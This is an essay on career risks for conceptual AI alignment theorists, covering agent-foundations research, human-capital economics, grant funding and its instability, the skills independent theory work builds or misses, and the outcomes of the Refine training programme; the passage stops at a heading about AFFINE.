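# Career risks and exit paths for conceptual alignment theorists

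## What is career capital, and what does a conceptual alignment theorist need it for?

AI alignment is the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. Many alignment researchers train, test and look inside existing models. Conceptual alignment theorists instead ask what it would take for an advanced AI to pursue intended goals, and they work mainly by argument, definition and mathematics, with few or no experiments. Some have spent years at this without a degree, a peer-reviewed paper or any engineering experience. They live on grants that cover one person's living costs and research, usually for six to twelve months, with no promise of renewal. When they need or want to do something else, it matters what they gained in those years that another employer would pay for.

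### When would an agent trust its successor?

Agent foundations is the branch of conceptual alignment theory that studies how idealised agents reason, decide, modify themselves and trust one another. The *Agent Foundations* topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, describes the subject as "fundamental confusions about intelligent agents". One of those confusions concerns an agent that is about to build, or become, something more capable.

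*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is a survey written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the main employer of agent foundations researchers. It points out that when an agent builds a successor, the first agent has the power to decide exactly what to make, but the successor has the power that comes from being far more intelligent. People face a mild version of this difficulty when they plan a drive to a new city, because they choose the route in advance but trust their later selves to work out the individual steps. The theorist wants to know what could justify that trust when the later self is more intelligent and nobody can predict its moves.

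Suppose an AI system acts only after it has proved, from fixed axioms, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that uses the same axioms but searches faster and finds proofs the first system would never reach. The first system cannot check those proofs one by one beforehand. It needs a blanket guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If □P stands for "P is provable", the guarantee is □P → P, for every sentence P. Here a result in logic from 1955, Löb's theorem, gets in the way:

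□(□P → P) → □P

If a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can already prove P. A system that proved this guarantee for every sentence would therefore prove every sentence, including "this dangerous action is safe" and "0 = 1", so its proofs would be worthless. The first system can justify trusting a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation reasons less powerfully than the one before. Trust without justification does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that trust their future selves without reason and put a task off forever because they can always do it later.

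Progress on this has been slow. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) sets out the difficulty and discusses two ways to construct an endless chain of agents in which each can justify activating the next and deductive power never drops below a chosen level. Eleven years later, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) was still proposing ways around Löb's theorem. It showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent reasons about itself, and offered two replacements. Abram Demski, one of the best-known researchers in this line of work, described the results so far as "very theoretical" and a long way from concrete advice on real systems in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024). In the discussion below the post, Demski reported losing interest in the logical approach because results based on probability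 looked strong enough and less suspicious, although no experiment had refuted the logical work.

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair (2025) gives the usual reason there is no test: the powerful agents that the theory describes do not exist yet, and current models do not display the behaviour in question. *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, adds that observations of intelligent agents generalise badly because such agents can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often on purpose. A colleague can check whether a proof is valid, but nobody can yet check whether its definitions pick out the thing that will matter.

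In a long reply to Altair's essay, one reader objected that humans and present-day models are both available as test cases, and that a theory with no bearing on either is unlikely to fit the systems that come next. Another reader cited Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments in response, and the first replied that experiments later checked and corrected such ideas. Who is right hardly matters for a theorist's career, because either way a theorist can work carefully for years and have no result that an outsider could recognise as success or failure.

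The field has also admitted people without the usual credentials. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) announced Refine, the alignment company's three-month incubator for new conceptual researchers. Its list of "misguided requirements" included mastering mathematics and philosophy and having a background in machine learning, though it acknowledged that people who start alone struggle to get any feedback. Demski's current MATS listing asks for the ability to read and write proofs and some fluency with probability, but it doesn't list a degree as essential. This openness helps talented outsiders, but it also means that someone can enter the field and do well without acquiring the qualifications that other employers ask for first.

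### The five parts of career capital

Career capital is whatever puts a person in a better position for later work. The term is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, largely through the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. In 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) the components are skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and runway, meaning savings. For a theorist a slightly different five are more useful:

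- skills, such as writing a proof or a working program;
- credentials, such as a degree, which an institution vouches for;
- track record, the finished work that a person can point to;
- connections, the people who know the person's work and would recommend or hire them;
- savings, which determine the runway, the number of months a person can live without income.

Track record needs its own category because theorists in this field can easily build one without earning credentials. A theorist may have a decade of finished work and no certificate for any of it. People keep their character whichever career path they take, so it is little help in comparing paths.

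A list like this leaves out who values each item. The older economics of training is more helpful on that question than most career advice.

### Becker's two kinds of training

In *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), the economist Gary Becker divided on-the-job training into two kinds. General training makes a worker more productive at many firms. For example, a machinist trained in the army is useful to steel and aircraft companies. Specific training raises productivity more at the firm that provides it than elsewhere, and in the extreme case has no value to anyone else. Becker's examples include training missile crews and teaching new employees how their company works. Most training is a mixture of the two.

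The division of costs follows from what rival employers would offer. If a firm paid for general training, rivals could bid the trained worker away and the firm would lose its money. So the worker pays, by accepting a lower wage while learning. Specific training does not raise the worker's wage elsewhere, so the worker has no reason to bear all the cost, and the firm hesitates to bear it all because the worker may quit. They share it. Becker's formula for the wage during training is

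W = MP′ − (1 − a)C

where MP′ is what the worker could have produced without stopping to train, C is the full cost of the training, and a is the share of the later return that the firm collects. With completely general training a is zero and the worker carries the whole of C. Where the training is specific, a worker who has paid part of the cost and then loses the job suffers a capital loss, since no equally good job exists elsewhere. Becker calls capital of this sort "very illiquid", much as one might speak of a factory that nobody wants to buy.

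The same distinction applies to a theorist if we replace the firm with a research field. Portable capital is career capital that strangers outside the alignment field recognise and value, while field-specific capital counts only among people who already know the field. *Career capital*, an older 80,000 Hours article, similarly contrasts "transferable" with "specialist" capital and warns that specialising raises the risk that one's skills will lose value if the situation changes.

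Becker's idea of firm-specific training only partly fits a theorist's skills, because the field has several funders and employers, and a theorist who loses one may find another. But Becker also argues that how specific training is depends partly on the labour market, and that practically all training becomes specific where one employer dominates. The fewer organisations pay for agent foundations work, the closer a theorist comes to having firm-specific training.

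The comparison also suggests that the theorist bears the risk. A firm that has paid for specific training loses money when the worker leaves, so it has a reason to offer more than the worker could get elsewhere. A charity that funds one year of someone's research has no such return to protect. It does cover living costs, which no profit-seeking firm in Becker's model would do for skills that other organisations can use. But the theorist still bears the cost of general training, by giving up the difference between the grant and the wage available elsewhere each year. The theorist also takes on the risk of specific training, because the skills are valued in only one small market.

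### What a typical theorist holds

Consider someone with a few years of forum posts, a name that a few dozen researchers know, self-taught mathematics and no degree.

| Holding | Part of career capital | Portable or field-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on alignment forums | Track record | Field-specific: a stranger cannot tell a good one from a poor one |
| A name known to a few dozen researchers | Connections | Field-specific, except where one of them works or has influence elsewhere |
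| Self-taught mathematics | Skills | Potentially portable, once the person can prove it to a stranger |
| No degree | Credentials | Nothing to carry in either direction; the gap costs more outside the field |
| Money left over from grants or earlier work | Savings | Portable |

Mathematical skill is hard to classify. In Becker's terms it is general, since probability theory is the same in a bank as in a research group, but strangers cannot see it. Becker noticed that firms know little about the ability of new employees and spend money finding out, and he classed that spending as a specific investment whenever the firm can keep what it learns from its rivals. Something similar happens to theorists, though nobody is keeping a secret. A small circle learns through comments, workshops and shared projects that a person reasons well, and the knowledge stays there because nobody outside would know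 whom to ask. The chapter on jobs in 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* says that a skill gained outside the usual routes has to be both verifiable and valued by employers. A theorist funded by a run of individual grants may have no organisation to list on a CV, and the chapter adds that recruiters find even an unknown organisation hard to evaluate.

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) says that one purpose of setting out a programme of work was to become "more legible" to other people. He also notes that many people who work on alignment do so outside the standard academic track.

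### Rising inside while options shrink outside

A theorist can therefore rise within the field while their options outside it shrink. Each year may bring better-known posts, invitations and perhaps students, but these mostly add to the field-specific rows of the table. Over the same years, someone of equal ability in a doctoral programme or a software company has been accumulating achievements that a stranger can verify, and very likely savings as well. The theorist can fall behind that person in outside options without losing any skill. Ordinary feedback doesn't reveal this, because nearly all of it comes from people inside the field, whose opinions carry little weight elsewhere.

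The career guide's chapter on career capital, also part of 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, opens with a similar case. Kate joined a nonprofit straight from university, soon hit a ceiling, went back to the corporate sector for several years, and now thinks that starting there would have been quicker. This is only one story, which an adviser chose to make a point. Kate also had an employer to name when she moved, so a theorist on grants could expect the same move to be harder.

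Even a theorist who means to stay in the field for life has reason to want outside options, because staying is only partly the theorist's decision. Demski is about as well established as anyone in agent foundations, yet posted "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding" on LessWrong in August 2024, and the call for collaborators later that year described an unpaid project. Grants for 2025 and 2026 followed, and in January 2026 *Understanding Trust: Project Update* invited donations for 2027. Demski mentions having a longer financial runway than those grants provide, and this history doesn't show what Demski could earn in another line of work. But if a co-author of the field's standard survey has to raise money a year or two at a time, a less known theorist should not count on doing better.

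Colleagues and funders can also lose interest in a theorist's research even when the mathematics is right. In late 2024, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier work on trust between agents and their successors who was still pursuing it, and attributed this partly to how soon people expect advanced AI to arrive. If advanced AI is close, research that needs decades looks like a poor use of money and talent.

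Specialising can still be worthwhile. In its older article, 80,000 Hours judged that the rewards often outweigh the downsides, especially for people who keep some backup options. According to the EA Forum's *Career capital*, the charity has moved away from its early emphasis on flexible capital and towards whatever is most useful in the highest-impact jobs. That advice seems sound for specialists in fields with many employers, but less so in agent foundations, where there are so few.

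TsviBT, a researcher who has spent about a decade on the hardest parts of the problem, warns in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that the most important problems tend to be illegible, so they attract less funding, fewer positions and less mentorship. TsviBT advises readers to keep "lines of retreat" open as far as they can, and to notice when they are secretly hoping an idea is good because it might bring recognition or a grant, which is easier to admit for a theorist who could earn a living another way.

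## How do short grants shape what a theorist builds up?

Until the summer of 2026, a theorist with no employer could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charity fund that paid many independent alignment researchers. EA Funds, the effective altruism grantmaker that housed it, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017 in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). They total just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. The LTFF has closed, so advice written for its applicants needs checking against what has replaced it.

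### Groundwork and application

John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) made life on these grants sound very appealing. Wentworth was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year and worked on a self-chosen agenda. Each grant application took Wentworth about a day, and decisions usually came in about a month. Wentworth wrote that the LTFF's managers complained of having too few good projects to fund.

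The groundwork took much longer than that single day. Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things over the next year and got a first grant in late 2019. Wentworth guessed that someone with the same background who knew the goal from the start might need only a few months to read up on the field, settle on a strategy, post about it and respond to comments. Those months are unpaid. Wentworth also had advantages that many theorists lack, including undergraduate coursework that looked "an awful lot like a PhD program" and a profession to return to. The guide is for people who already have roughly graduate-level technical skills, with or without the degree. The $90,000 is not a reliable forecast for a reader with neither those skills nor an earlier profession.

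To explain who got money, Wentworth summarised a rough model from Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers. An applicant usually needed one of these:

- an application that showed a real grasp of the alignment problem and a serious research strategy, which was rare;
- a reference from someone the managers already knew and trusted;
- writing online that showed the same grasp, typically posts and comments on LessWrong.

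Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on public writing, which over time would also bring them the connections they need for a reference. Degrees and publications aren't on the list, and Wentworth warned that the managers would disapprove of attempts to sound prestigious. Newcomers therefore spend much of their unpaid groundwork time on forum posts, which are valued mainly within the field.

### The wait for a decision

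The LTFF made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. Asya Bergal, its departing chair, admitted in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (2023) that it had not stayed fast and reliable as it grew. The median reply between January 2022 and April 2023 still took 29 days, much as Wentworth had described, but the mean over the fund's whole life was 54 days because a few applicants waited a very long time. Money was also getting tighter, and at the end of 2022 the managers raised their standard to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 they put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still met it, and at least one applicant in the queue heard nothing for months.

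JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support, a small organisation funded by grants from the LTFF and others, found not knowing when a grant decision would arrive harder than the wait itself. Hepburn would rather expect an answer in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect it in 30 and get it in 35. Published average response times didn't help, since an applicant who has waited a few days past the median still can't tell whether the reply will come tomorrow or in another month. Hepburn lost sleep over when it was polite to send a reminder to the person deciding whether Hepburn still had a job, and eventually closed the organisation, partly to avoid ever applying for a grant again.

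The LTFF's managers then decided to close the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives several reasons, including that other funders had arrived and the managers wanted to do other work. Another reason matters especially to theorists: unlike grants to organisations, grants to individuals were often legally complex, took disproportionate time and created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund. Because of this, the fund's head had begun to limit which grants to consider. EA Funds is working on smoother procedures, but individual researchers are still harder to fund than registered charities.

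### Who pays individual theorists now

The Transformative AI Fund is one of the two successors that matter most. EA Funds launched it with a seed grant of about $1 million and a full-time team. Individuals can apply at any time, but the fund's founders want to get new projects started. They believe the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and training grants, but too few organisations able to absorb the donations they expect from people who have grown rich from AI. A theorist in the third year of the same line of research may find it hard to present the work as a new project.

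The other is a funding platform, which Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced in July. Evaluators rank applications in the order they would fund them, donors choose which evaluators to follow, and donors who want the same project split the cost. Individuals are eligible, and Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* requires applicants to describe only what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and some logistical details. Wentworth's one-day application is therefore still possible, though Habryka considers it nearly impossible to send grants to Russia or India.

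Smaller sources fill some of the gaps. *Find funding fast* (2026), by Austin Chen, an organiser of the funding site Manifund, lists several that decide quickly, including $10,000 grants from the researcher Leo Gao. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) invited applications from individuals without a legal entity. Other new programmes suit experimental work better. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, offers credits for the company's model-training service, which can't be used for living costs. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money and office space, but favours "AI-first" projects whose members will work in person in San Francisco or Berlin.

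| Source in 2026 | Sum | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | Always open; no promised reply time yet |
| Lightcone Commons | Set by evaluators and donors | Quarterly rounds; about two months from deadline to decision, then up to a month for payment |
| grantmaking.ai | Shares of a $1 million pool | Decisions on a rolling basis until 28 July |
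| Leo Gao's microgrants | $10,000 | Fast |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 in computing credits | Announced in August |
| Foresight Institute | Money, office space, computing or a mix | Deadline of 31 October |

These funders advertise sums rather than lengths. At Wentworth's 2021 income, $10,000 would last about six weeks and $150,000 would last twenty months.

Waiting times have probably got longer for the typical applicant. One commenter on Habryka's announcement calculated that quarterly rounds with a two-month review would mean waits of two to five months. Habryka replied that the average should be nearer two months, that some donors would let trusted people make small grants within a week or two, and that monthly rounds might follow in early 2027. According to the announcement, anyone who missed the August deadline could expect an answer around 23 January. Lightcone Commons had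 decided its first round by November. Its website says the average charitable application takes more than six months, so a wait of two or three is relatively quick. But theorists between grants have to wait without the salary that university researchers usually have.

The odds of getting a grant are harder to establish. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, gives the LTFF's 2023 acceptance rate as 19.3%, but it also puts the fund's lifetime giving at $20 million, far below EA Funds' own figure, so the rate is not very reliable. Better-documented programmes accept a smaller share of applicants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a general small-grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications, or about 6%. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced 60 alignment grants after receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, a rate of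 at most 7.5%. Neither figure is specific to lone theorists, whose chances could be better or worse depending on how much the evaluator values theory. Still, anyone planning on these grants will probably be refused at times, and Wentworth's description of a fund short of good applicants is out of date.

### What the grant pays, and what it leaves out

A guest manager of the LTFF once said that the fund was often keen to pay people 70% of what they would earn in industry to try alignment research for about six months, and to continue the support if they seemed to be doing well. The manager said the discount was "basically to prevent grift" and usually stayed in place after a successful trial. Someone who could earn $300,000 elsewhere would probably get less than 70%, while someone who could earn only $50,000 might get the full amount or more.

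The 70% rule tied grant size to what the applicant could earn outside the field. A theorist with no degree or engineering experience would earn less in industry than an equally good theorist who used to write software, and so could expect a smaller grant. A degree or engineering experience could therefore raise a theorist's grant even if they never meant to leave the field.

The theorist is also self-employed, with no manager to set problems or point out that a line of work is going badly. Wentworth considered this freedom a very big advantage for the right sort of person, but noted that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining what is wrong takes so much work. Wentworth advised newcomers to message people and ask for feedback. An employee gets some feedback from colleagues without asking, and when the job ends, can usually name a manager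 who watched them work and will vouch for them. A grantee may have only a fund manager who read an application as a reference. Pension contributions come out of the grant, and in many countries, including the United States, the self-employed generally can't claim ordinary unemployment benefits when the grant ends.

Some programmes reduce this problem. The Dovetail fellowship, mentioned in LessWrong's *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, supports people doing agent foundations research and encourages them to post about their work. That gives a newcomer some peers and an organisation to name on a CV, though few employers outside the field will have heard of it.

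### Why renewal favours field-specific capital

At Lightcone Commons' current pace, three months can pass between the application deadline and payment, so someone on a six-month grant who wants no break in income must apply again halfway through. Evaluators then have three months of work to judge. In that time a theorist can write several posts but is unlikely to get a paper through peer review. Learning to build software would make the theorist more employable, but it would do little for the renewal and leave less research to show. A theorist on short grants therefore has a steady incentive to put spare effort into whatever the evaluators will read.

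Those evaluators are a small group. The announcement of Lightcone Commons names seven for the first round. One co-founded MIRI, one is its president, and two, Habryka and former LTFF head Caleb Parikh, helped run the LTFF. Parikh also runs another fund that is contributing to the round and advises the Transformative AI Fund. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs both Lightcone Commons and LessWrong, where theorists post much of the work that evaluators judge. A theorist who applies to several funders may therefore meet the same few people at each. One reader of the LTFF's closing announcement expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people distributing the money, simply because the field is so small.

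This concentration has advantages for theorists. The evaluators understand the work, and people from MIRI are probably more open to agent foundations than almost any other grantmaker. The platform has no vetoes, so one enthusiastic evaluator with a large enough budget can be enough to fund an applicant. For a career, though, the concentration comes close to Becker's case of a single dominant employer, because each renewal mainly makes the theorist better at persuading the same dozen or so people.

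The donors' money may also disappear all at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the largest donors and the AI company employees who give have much of their wealth invested in AI. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. In such a crash, a theorist could lose every funder within the same few months, while technology companies were also halting hiring.

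Theorists can lose their funding abruptly when a renewal is rejected. Hepburn knew someone who had a year's funding, applied for another year and was rejected, and compared the experience to being fired, without severance pay, by a manager one has never met. Funders also turned down renewals for the independent researcher Richard Möhn. Hepburn heard from other people who had won grants more than once but stopped applying because the process had been so unpleasant. Hepburn acknowledged hearing far more complaints after announcing the closure, so these stories don't show how common such experiences are.

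*A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argues that many people now doing useful work on existential risk owe much of their career start to the LTFF, and suggests searching for the names of respected junior researchers alongside "LTFF". That search would find plenty of successes, but because it starts from people who already have good reputations, it can't measure how many grantees left with nothing to show an employer.

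### Two grants and a gap

This example uses invented numbers. A theorist who could earn $100,000 a year in industry receives six-month grants at 70% of that rate, or $35,000 each. Tax takes 25%, living costs are $3,000 a month, and the theorist starts with $6,000 in savings. The theorist applies for the second grant as the first runs out, then waits two months for a decision and another month for payment. The theorist spends two weeks of each grant on paperwork and reports, and five weeks of the gap between grants applying to several funders and some employers.

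| | First grant (6 months) | Gap (3 months) | Second grant (6 months) | All 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | $26,250 | $0 | $26,250 | $52,500 |
| Living costs | $18,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 | $45,000 |
| Savings at the end | $14,250 | $5,250 | $13,500 | $13,500 |
| Runway at the end | 4.75 months | 1.75 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Weeks left for research | 24 of 26 | 8 of 13 | 24 of 26 | 56 of 65 |

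During the three months without pay, the theorist spends everything saved from the first grant, plus $750. Over all fifteen months, the theorist earns 56% of the industry wage, because the grants pay 70% of it for only twelve months. The theorist loses fairly little research time, although eight of the 56 weeks of research are unpaid. Someone with the same living costs and tax rate would have saved $48,750 in the industry job over those fifteen months, compared with the theorist's $7,500.

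This outcome also depends on meeting the deadline and winning the second grant. If the funder refuses the application, the theorist finds out two months into the gap, with $8,250 left and less than three months to find a job. If the theorist misses the deadline and has to wait for the next quarterly round, the gap grows to six months and the savings run out about five weeks before the money arrives. Applying halfway through the first grant would avoid the gap if three months of work were enough to win the second.

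## Which skills does conceptual work build, and which does it leave out?

The theorist in that example spends just over a year on research. Nobody seems to have tested theorists before and after such a period, so their daily work is the best guide to what they learn. The organisers of two training programmes for theorists, Refine in 2022 and AFFINE in 2026, have also published frank accounts of how their participants fared.

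### What the work trains

Conceptual theorists get a lot of practice at turning a vague worry into a question someone could answer. For example, Löb's theorem had no bearing on whether we could trust an AI's successor until someone had decided what to count as an agent, a proof and a guarantee. Johannes C. Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research, thinks a researcher has to be able to keep going when there is no obvious next step, looking at the problem from different angles until something becomes clearer. In the same comment on AFFINE's funding proposal for its seminar, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), Mayer reported that students tended to escape into easier tasks. A subject like linear algebra may be hard, but it is easier in this sense because a student knows what to do next.

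Theorists also learn to find flaws in arguments. In an exercise called builder/breaker, one player proposes a plan for a safe AI system, the other looks for a way it could fail, and the first repairs it or starts again. A theorist working alone can play both sides. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT recommends doing the exercise five or ten times as much as one otherwise would, and starting with complete plans. A beginner who examines only components may not notice when a plan has merely moved the difficulty from one component to another.

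Explanatory writing comes with the job, because forum posts are most theorists' main product and a confusing post gets few useful replies.

Conceptual work builds mathematical skill less evenly. Conjecture maintained that a lot of good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics, while Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *AGI safety career advice* (2023) that success in alignment theory seems to require exceptional mathematical skills. Both can be right, since the field includes informal essays as well as proofs. Theorists learn the mathematics their own questions require, so one of them might know provability logic well but never have studied statistics. That would puzzle an employer who expected them to know everything a mathematics degree covers.

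### What it seldom trains

Employees pick up many other skills without especially trying, because their colleagues and managers demand them.

| Skill | What builds it in an ordinary job | What a lone theorist has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a large codebase | Colleagues review each change, and a careless one breaks something that other people use | Short programs that nobody else runs, if any |
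| Running experiments | Shared equipment, and colleagues who have seen the same failure before | Arguments and thought experiments |
| Finishing a paper to a reviewer's standard | Supervisors and co-authors send drafts back, and referees can refuse the paper | A forum where the author decides when a post is ready |
| Meeting deadlines | Other people can't start until the work arrives | Application dates and grant reports |
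| Teamwork | People divide up a shared project and have to live with one another's decisions | Conversations and comments |
| Managing people | Responsibility for a junior colleague's work, with an experienced manager to consult | Nobody to manage |

Theorists who work at an institute, write with co-authors or supervise students avoid some of these gaps. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Adam Shimi reported getting "a crash course in management" from the work. Ngo would add the skill of getting things done inside large organisations to the list, and thinks most effective altruists lack it, partly because they have little corporate experience.

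A theorist can learn some of the missing skills alone. Ngo recommends replicating published papers, which teaches people to implement algorithms, debug code and interpret results. One reader, who had left a job to do independent research on AI models, suggested contributing to open-source software and talking to good engineers about how they work. The same reader makes decisions by playing an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider in turn, and writes notes of their imagined meetings. AI coding tools may now do much of the programming, but this role-play still gives a theorist no practice at delivering work on time to people who depend on it.

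### Why slow feedback matters

Practice improves a skill fastest when mistakes become apparent quickly. A programmer who breaks something often gets an error message within minutes, but a theorist who chooses the wrong definition may build on it for two years without any clear sign of the mistake.

The psychologist Gary Klein admired experts such as fire commanders, who can sense that a building is about to collapse, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professional judgement goes wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can spot a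 dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, because the cues exist and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Stock traders can't use reliable public cues in this way, because share prices already reflect them.

People whose intuitions are poor often can't tell. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure of each prediction, even though statistics from the training school showed that they were almost worthless. So a theorist's feeling that they have developed good judgement over several years is weak evidence that they have.

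These findings only partly apply to theorists. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, the answer that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning, whereas a theorist can check a proof line by line. Proofs also give fairly quick and clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review in which James Shanteau listed mathematicians and physicists, along with chess masters and test pilots, among the professions that develop real expertise. He listed stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts among those that performed poorly.

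The two conditions apply much more directly to research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones without guidance. Taste depends heavily on intuition, and nobody can yet observe whether a question about superintelligent systems was worth asking. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some parts of a job but not others. An auditor, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at detecting fraud. A theorist may similarly be able to judge reliably whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem matters. Kahneman suspects that such people become overconfident because good feedback on the tasks they do well makes them trust their judgement on the others.

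Colleagues' opinions are only partly reliable as a guide to whether an alignment theorist has good taste. Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by asking their peers, but they also want evidence that the peers' judgments reflect real success. Firefighters who say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain have watched both captains at work, whereas alignment theorists have no comparable evidence about one another's taste.

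Quick criticism can teach the wrong lesson, which is why Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, require feedback to be accurate as well as immediate. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing between patients, which spread the disease and confirmed the hunches. A newcomer who relies on a mentor's objections gets fast feedback, but it is only as accurate as the mentor's own theory.

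Useful criticism is also scarce. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organiser of another theory programme describes promising personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and planning to delegate it to technically skilled colleagues. But the organiser turned out to be the only team member with the necessary mix of technical knowledge, communication skills, understanding of alignment research and free time. The programme started two weeks late, and about 15 of the 298 applicants took part.

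### Five years of bad ideas

In *Most People Start With the Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), John Wentworth estimated how long newcomers take to develop good judgement. His guess was that most need about five years to get from their first bad idea to work on something plausibly useful. He called this an impression "based on very limited data", though other people have repeated it as established fact. A theorist on grants of six to twelve months would have to win five to ten in a row to get that far.

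The estimate also depends on Wentworth's opinion of which ideas are bad. The most common one is to train an AI to help align other AIs, and Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning begin with some version of it. One reader replied that these were reasonable research topics, even if nobody yet knew how to make them work. AFFINE's organisers, who share many of Wentworth's doubts, now regard handing alignment to weaker AI systems as the default outcome. A newcomer who has worked on the idea since 2022 might well be more employable today than one who moved on to something Wentworth preferred.

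Wentworth and another reader disagreed about how well people can judge such ideas without testing them. Wentworth argued that people often have plenty of real-world evidence about close analogues of a proposal and don't need an official experiment. The reader replied that correct reasoning is very difficult even with many experiments and nearly impossible without any. If the reader is right, five years of practice could make a theorist better at anticipating colleagues' objections but no better at choosing ideas.

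Wentworth thought newcomers could progress much faster by looking for holes in their own plans. In the summer of 2022, Wentworth used exercises of this kind to train about a dozen people at MATS, and had the "very tentative and subjective impression" that the programme saved the median participant about three years. Wentworth also expected someone who had founded and worked at a few startups to progress faster than someone from one big company, and either to progress faster than someone who had never left academia. Wentworth expected slower progress from people who spent their time deep in the technical details of a single approach, but that is how many engineers and doctoral students acquire skills that a stranger can recognise.

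### Refine's five participants

Refine was a small test of whether three months of intensive feedback could produce independent theorists. Conjecture hosted it from August to October 2022, the LTFF funded it, and participants received a stipend, travel and housing. Shimi wanted people who would develop their own radically different research agendas, as Wentworth and a few others had. Most existing programmes paired a newcomer with an established researcher, and Shimi worried that newcomers absorbed their mentor's view of the problem.

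Shimi looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", second for access to unusual ideas, and only third for an understanding of alignment. The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two had been deeply involved with the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

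According to Conjecture, the plan was for participants to spend two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people can learn anything reliable about alignment, then ten weeks working on their own ideas. Each participant would propose an idea and discuss its assumptions, strengths and weaknesses with Shimi. If the discussion opened up new directions, the participant would explore them. Otherwise, they would write up the idea and start another. Five established researchers, including Wentworth, agreed to judge at least some of the work.

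By the end, two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but neither was radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still building a bet, one had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment. Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 on the original target.

In an exit survey, all five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. They had met many researchers and become more productive, some at writing and others at revising ideas. Together they published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had a deep understanding of the problem, though others gave negative feedback. Some participants had worked in the field before they came.

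Shimi blamed the result partly on recruitment. Refine advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so it was never likely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant also needed to improve on at least one of four traits:

- wanting to start conceptual work as soon as possible;
- tolerating the emotional and material difficulties of independent research;
- generating their own ideas;
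- making mistakes and learning from them.

Shimi also thought the teaching should have begun with explicit exercises, a survey of existing research and a determined search for gaps in participants' understanding of alignment. There was no second cohort. By then, MATS and other programmes were training conceptual researchers, and Shimi had come to suspect that training new researchers was a way of leaving the hard questions to someone else.

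Five participants are too few to settle much. If each had a 20% chance of reaching the target, all five would still miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The result is strong evidence only against success rates above about 45%, and few people would have expected a rate that high from three months' work. Shimi's list of benefits is more informative for someone thinking about a career. It consists of forum posts, contacts in the field and a better understanding of alignment. Whatever the five did later, the list includes no software, peer-reviewed paper or anything else that an outside employer would readily recognise.

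### AFFINE's attempt to remove the pressure

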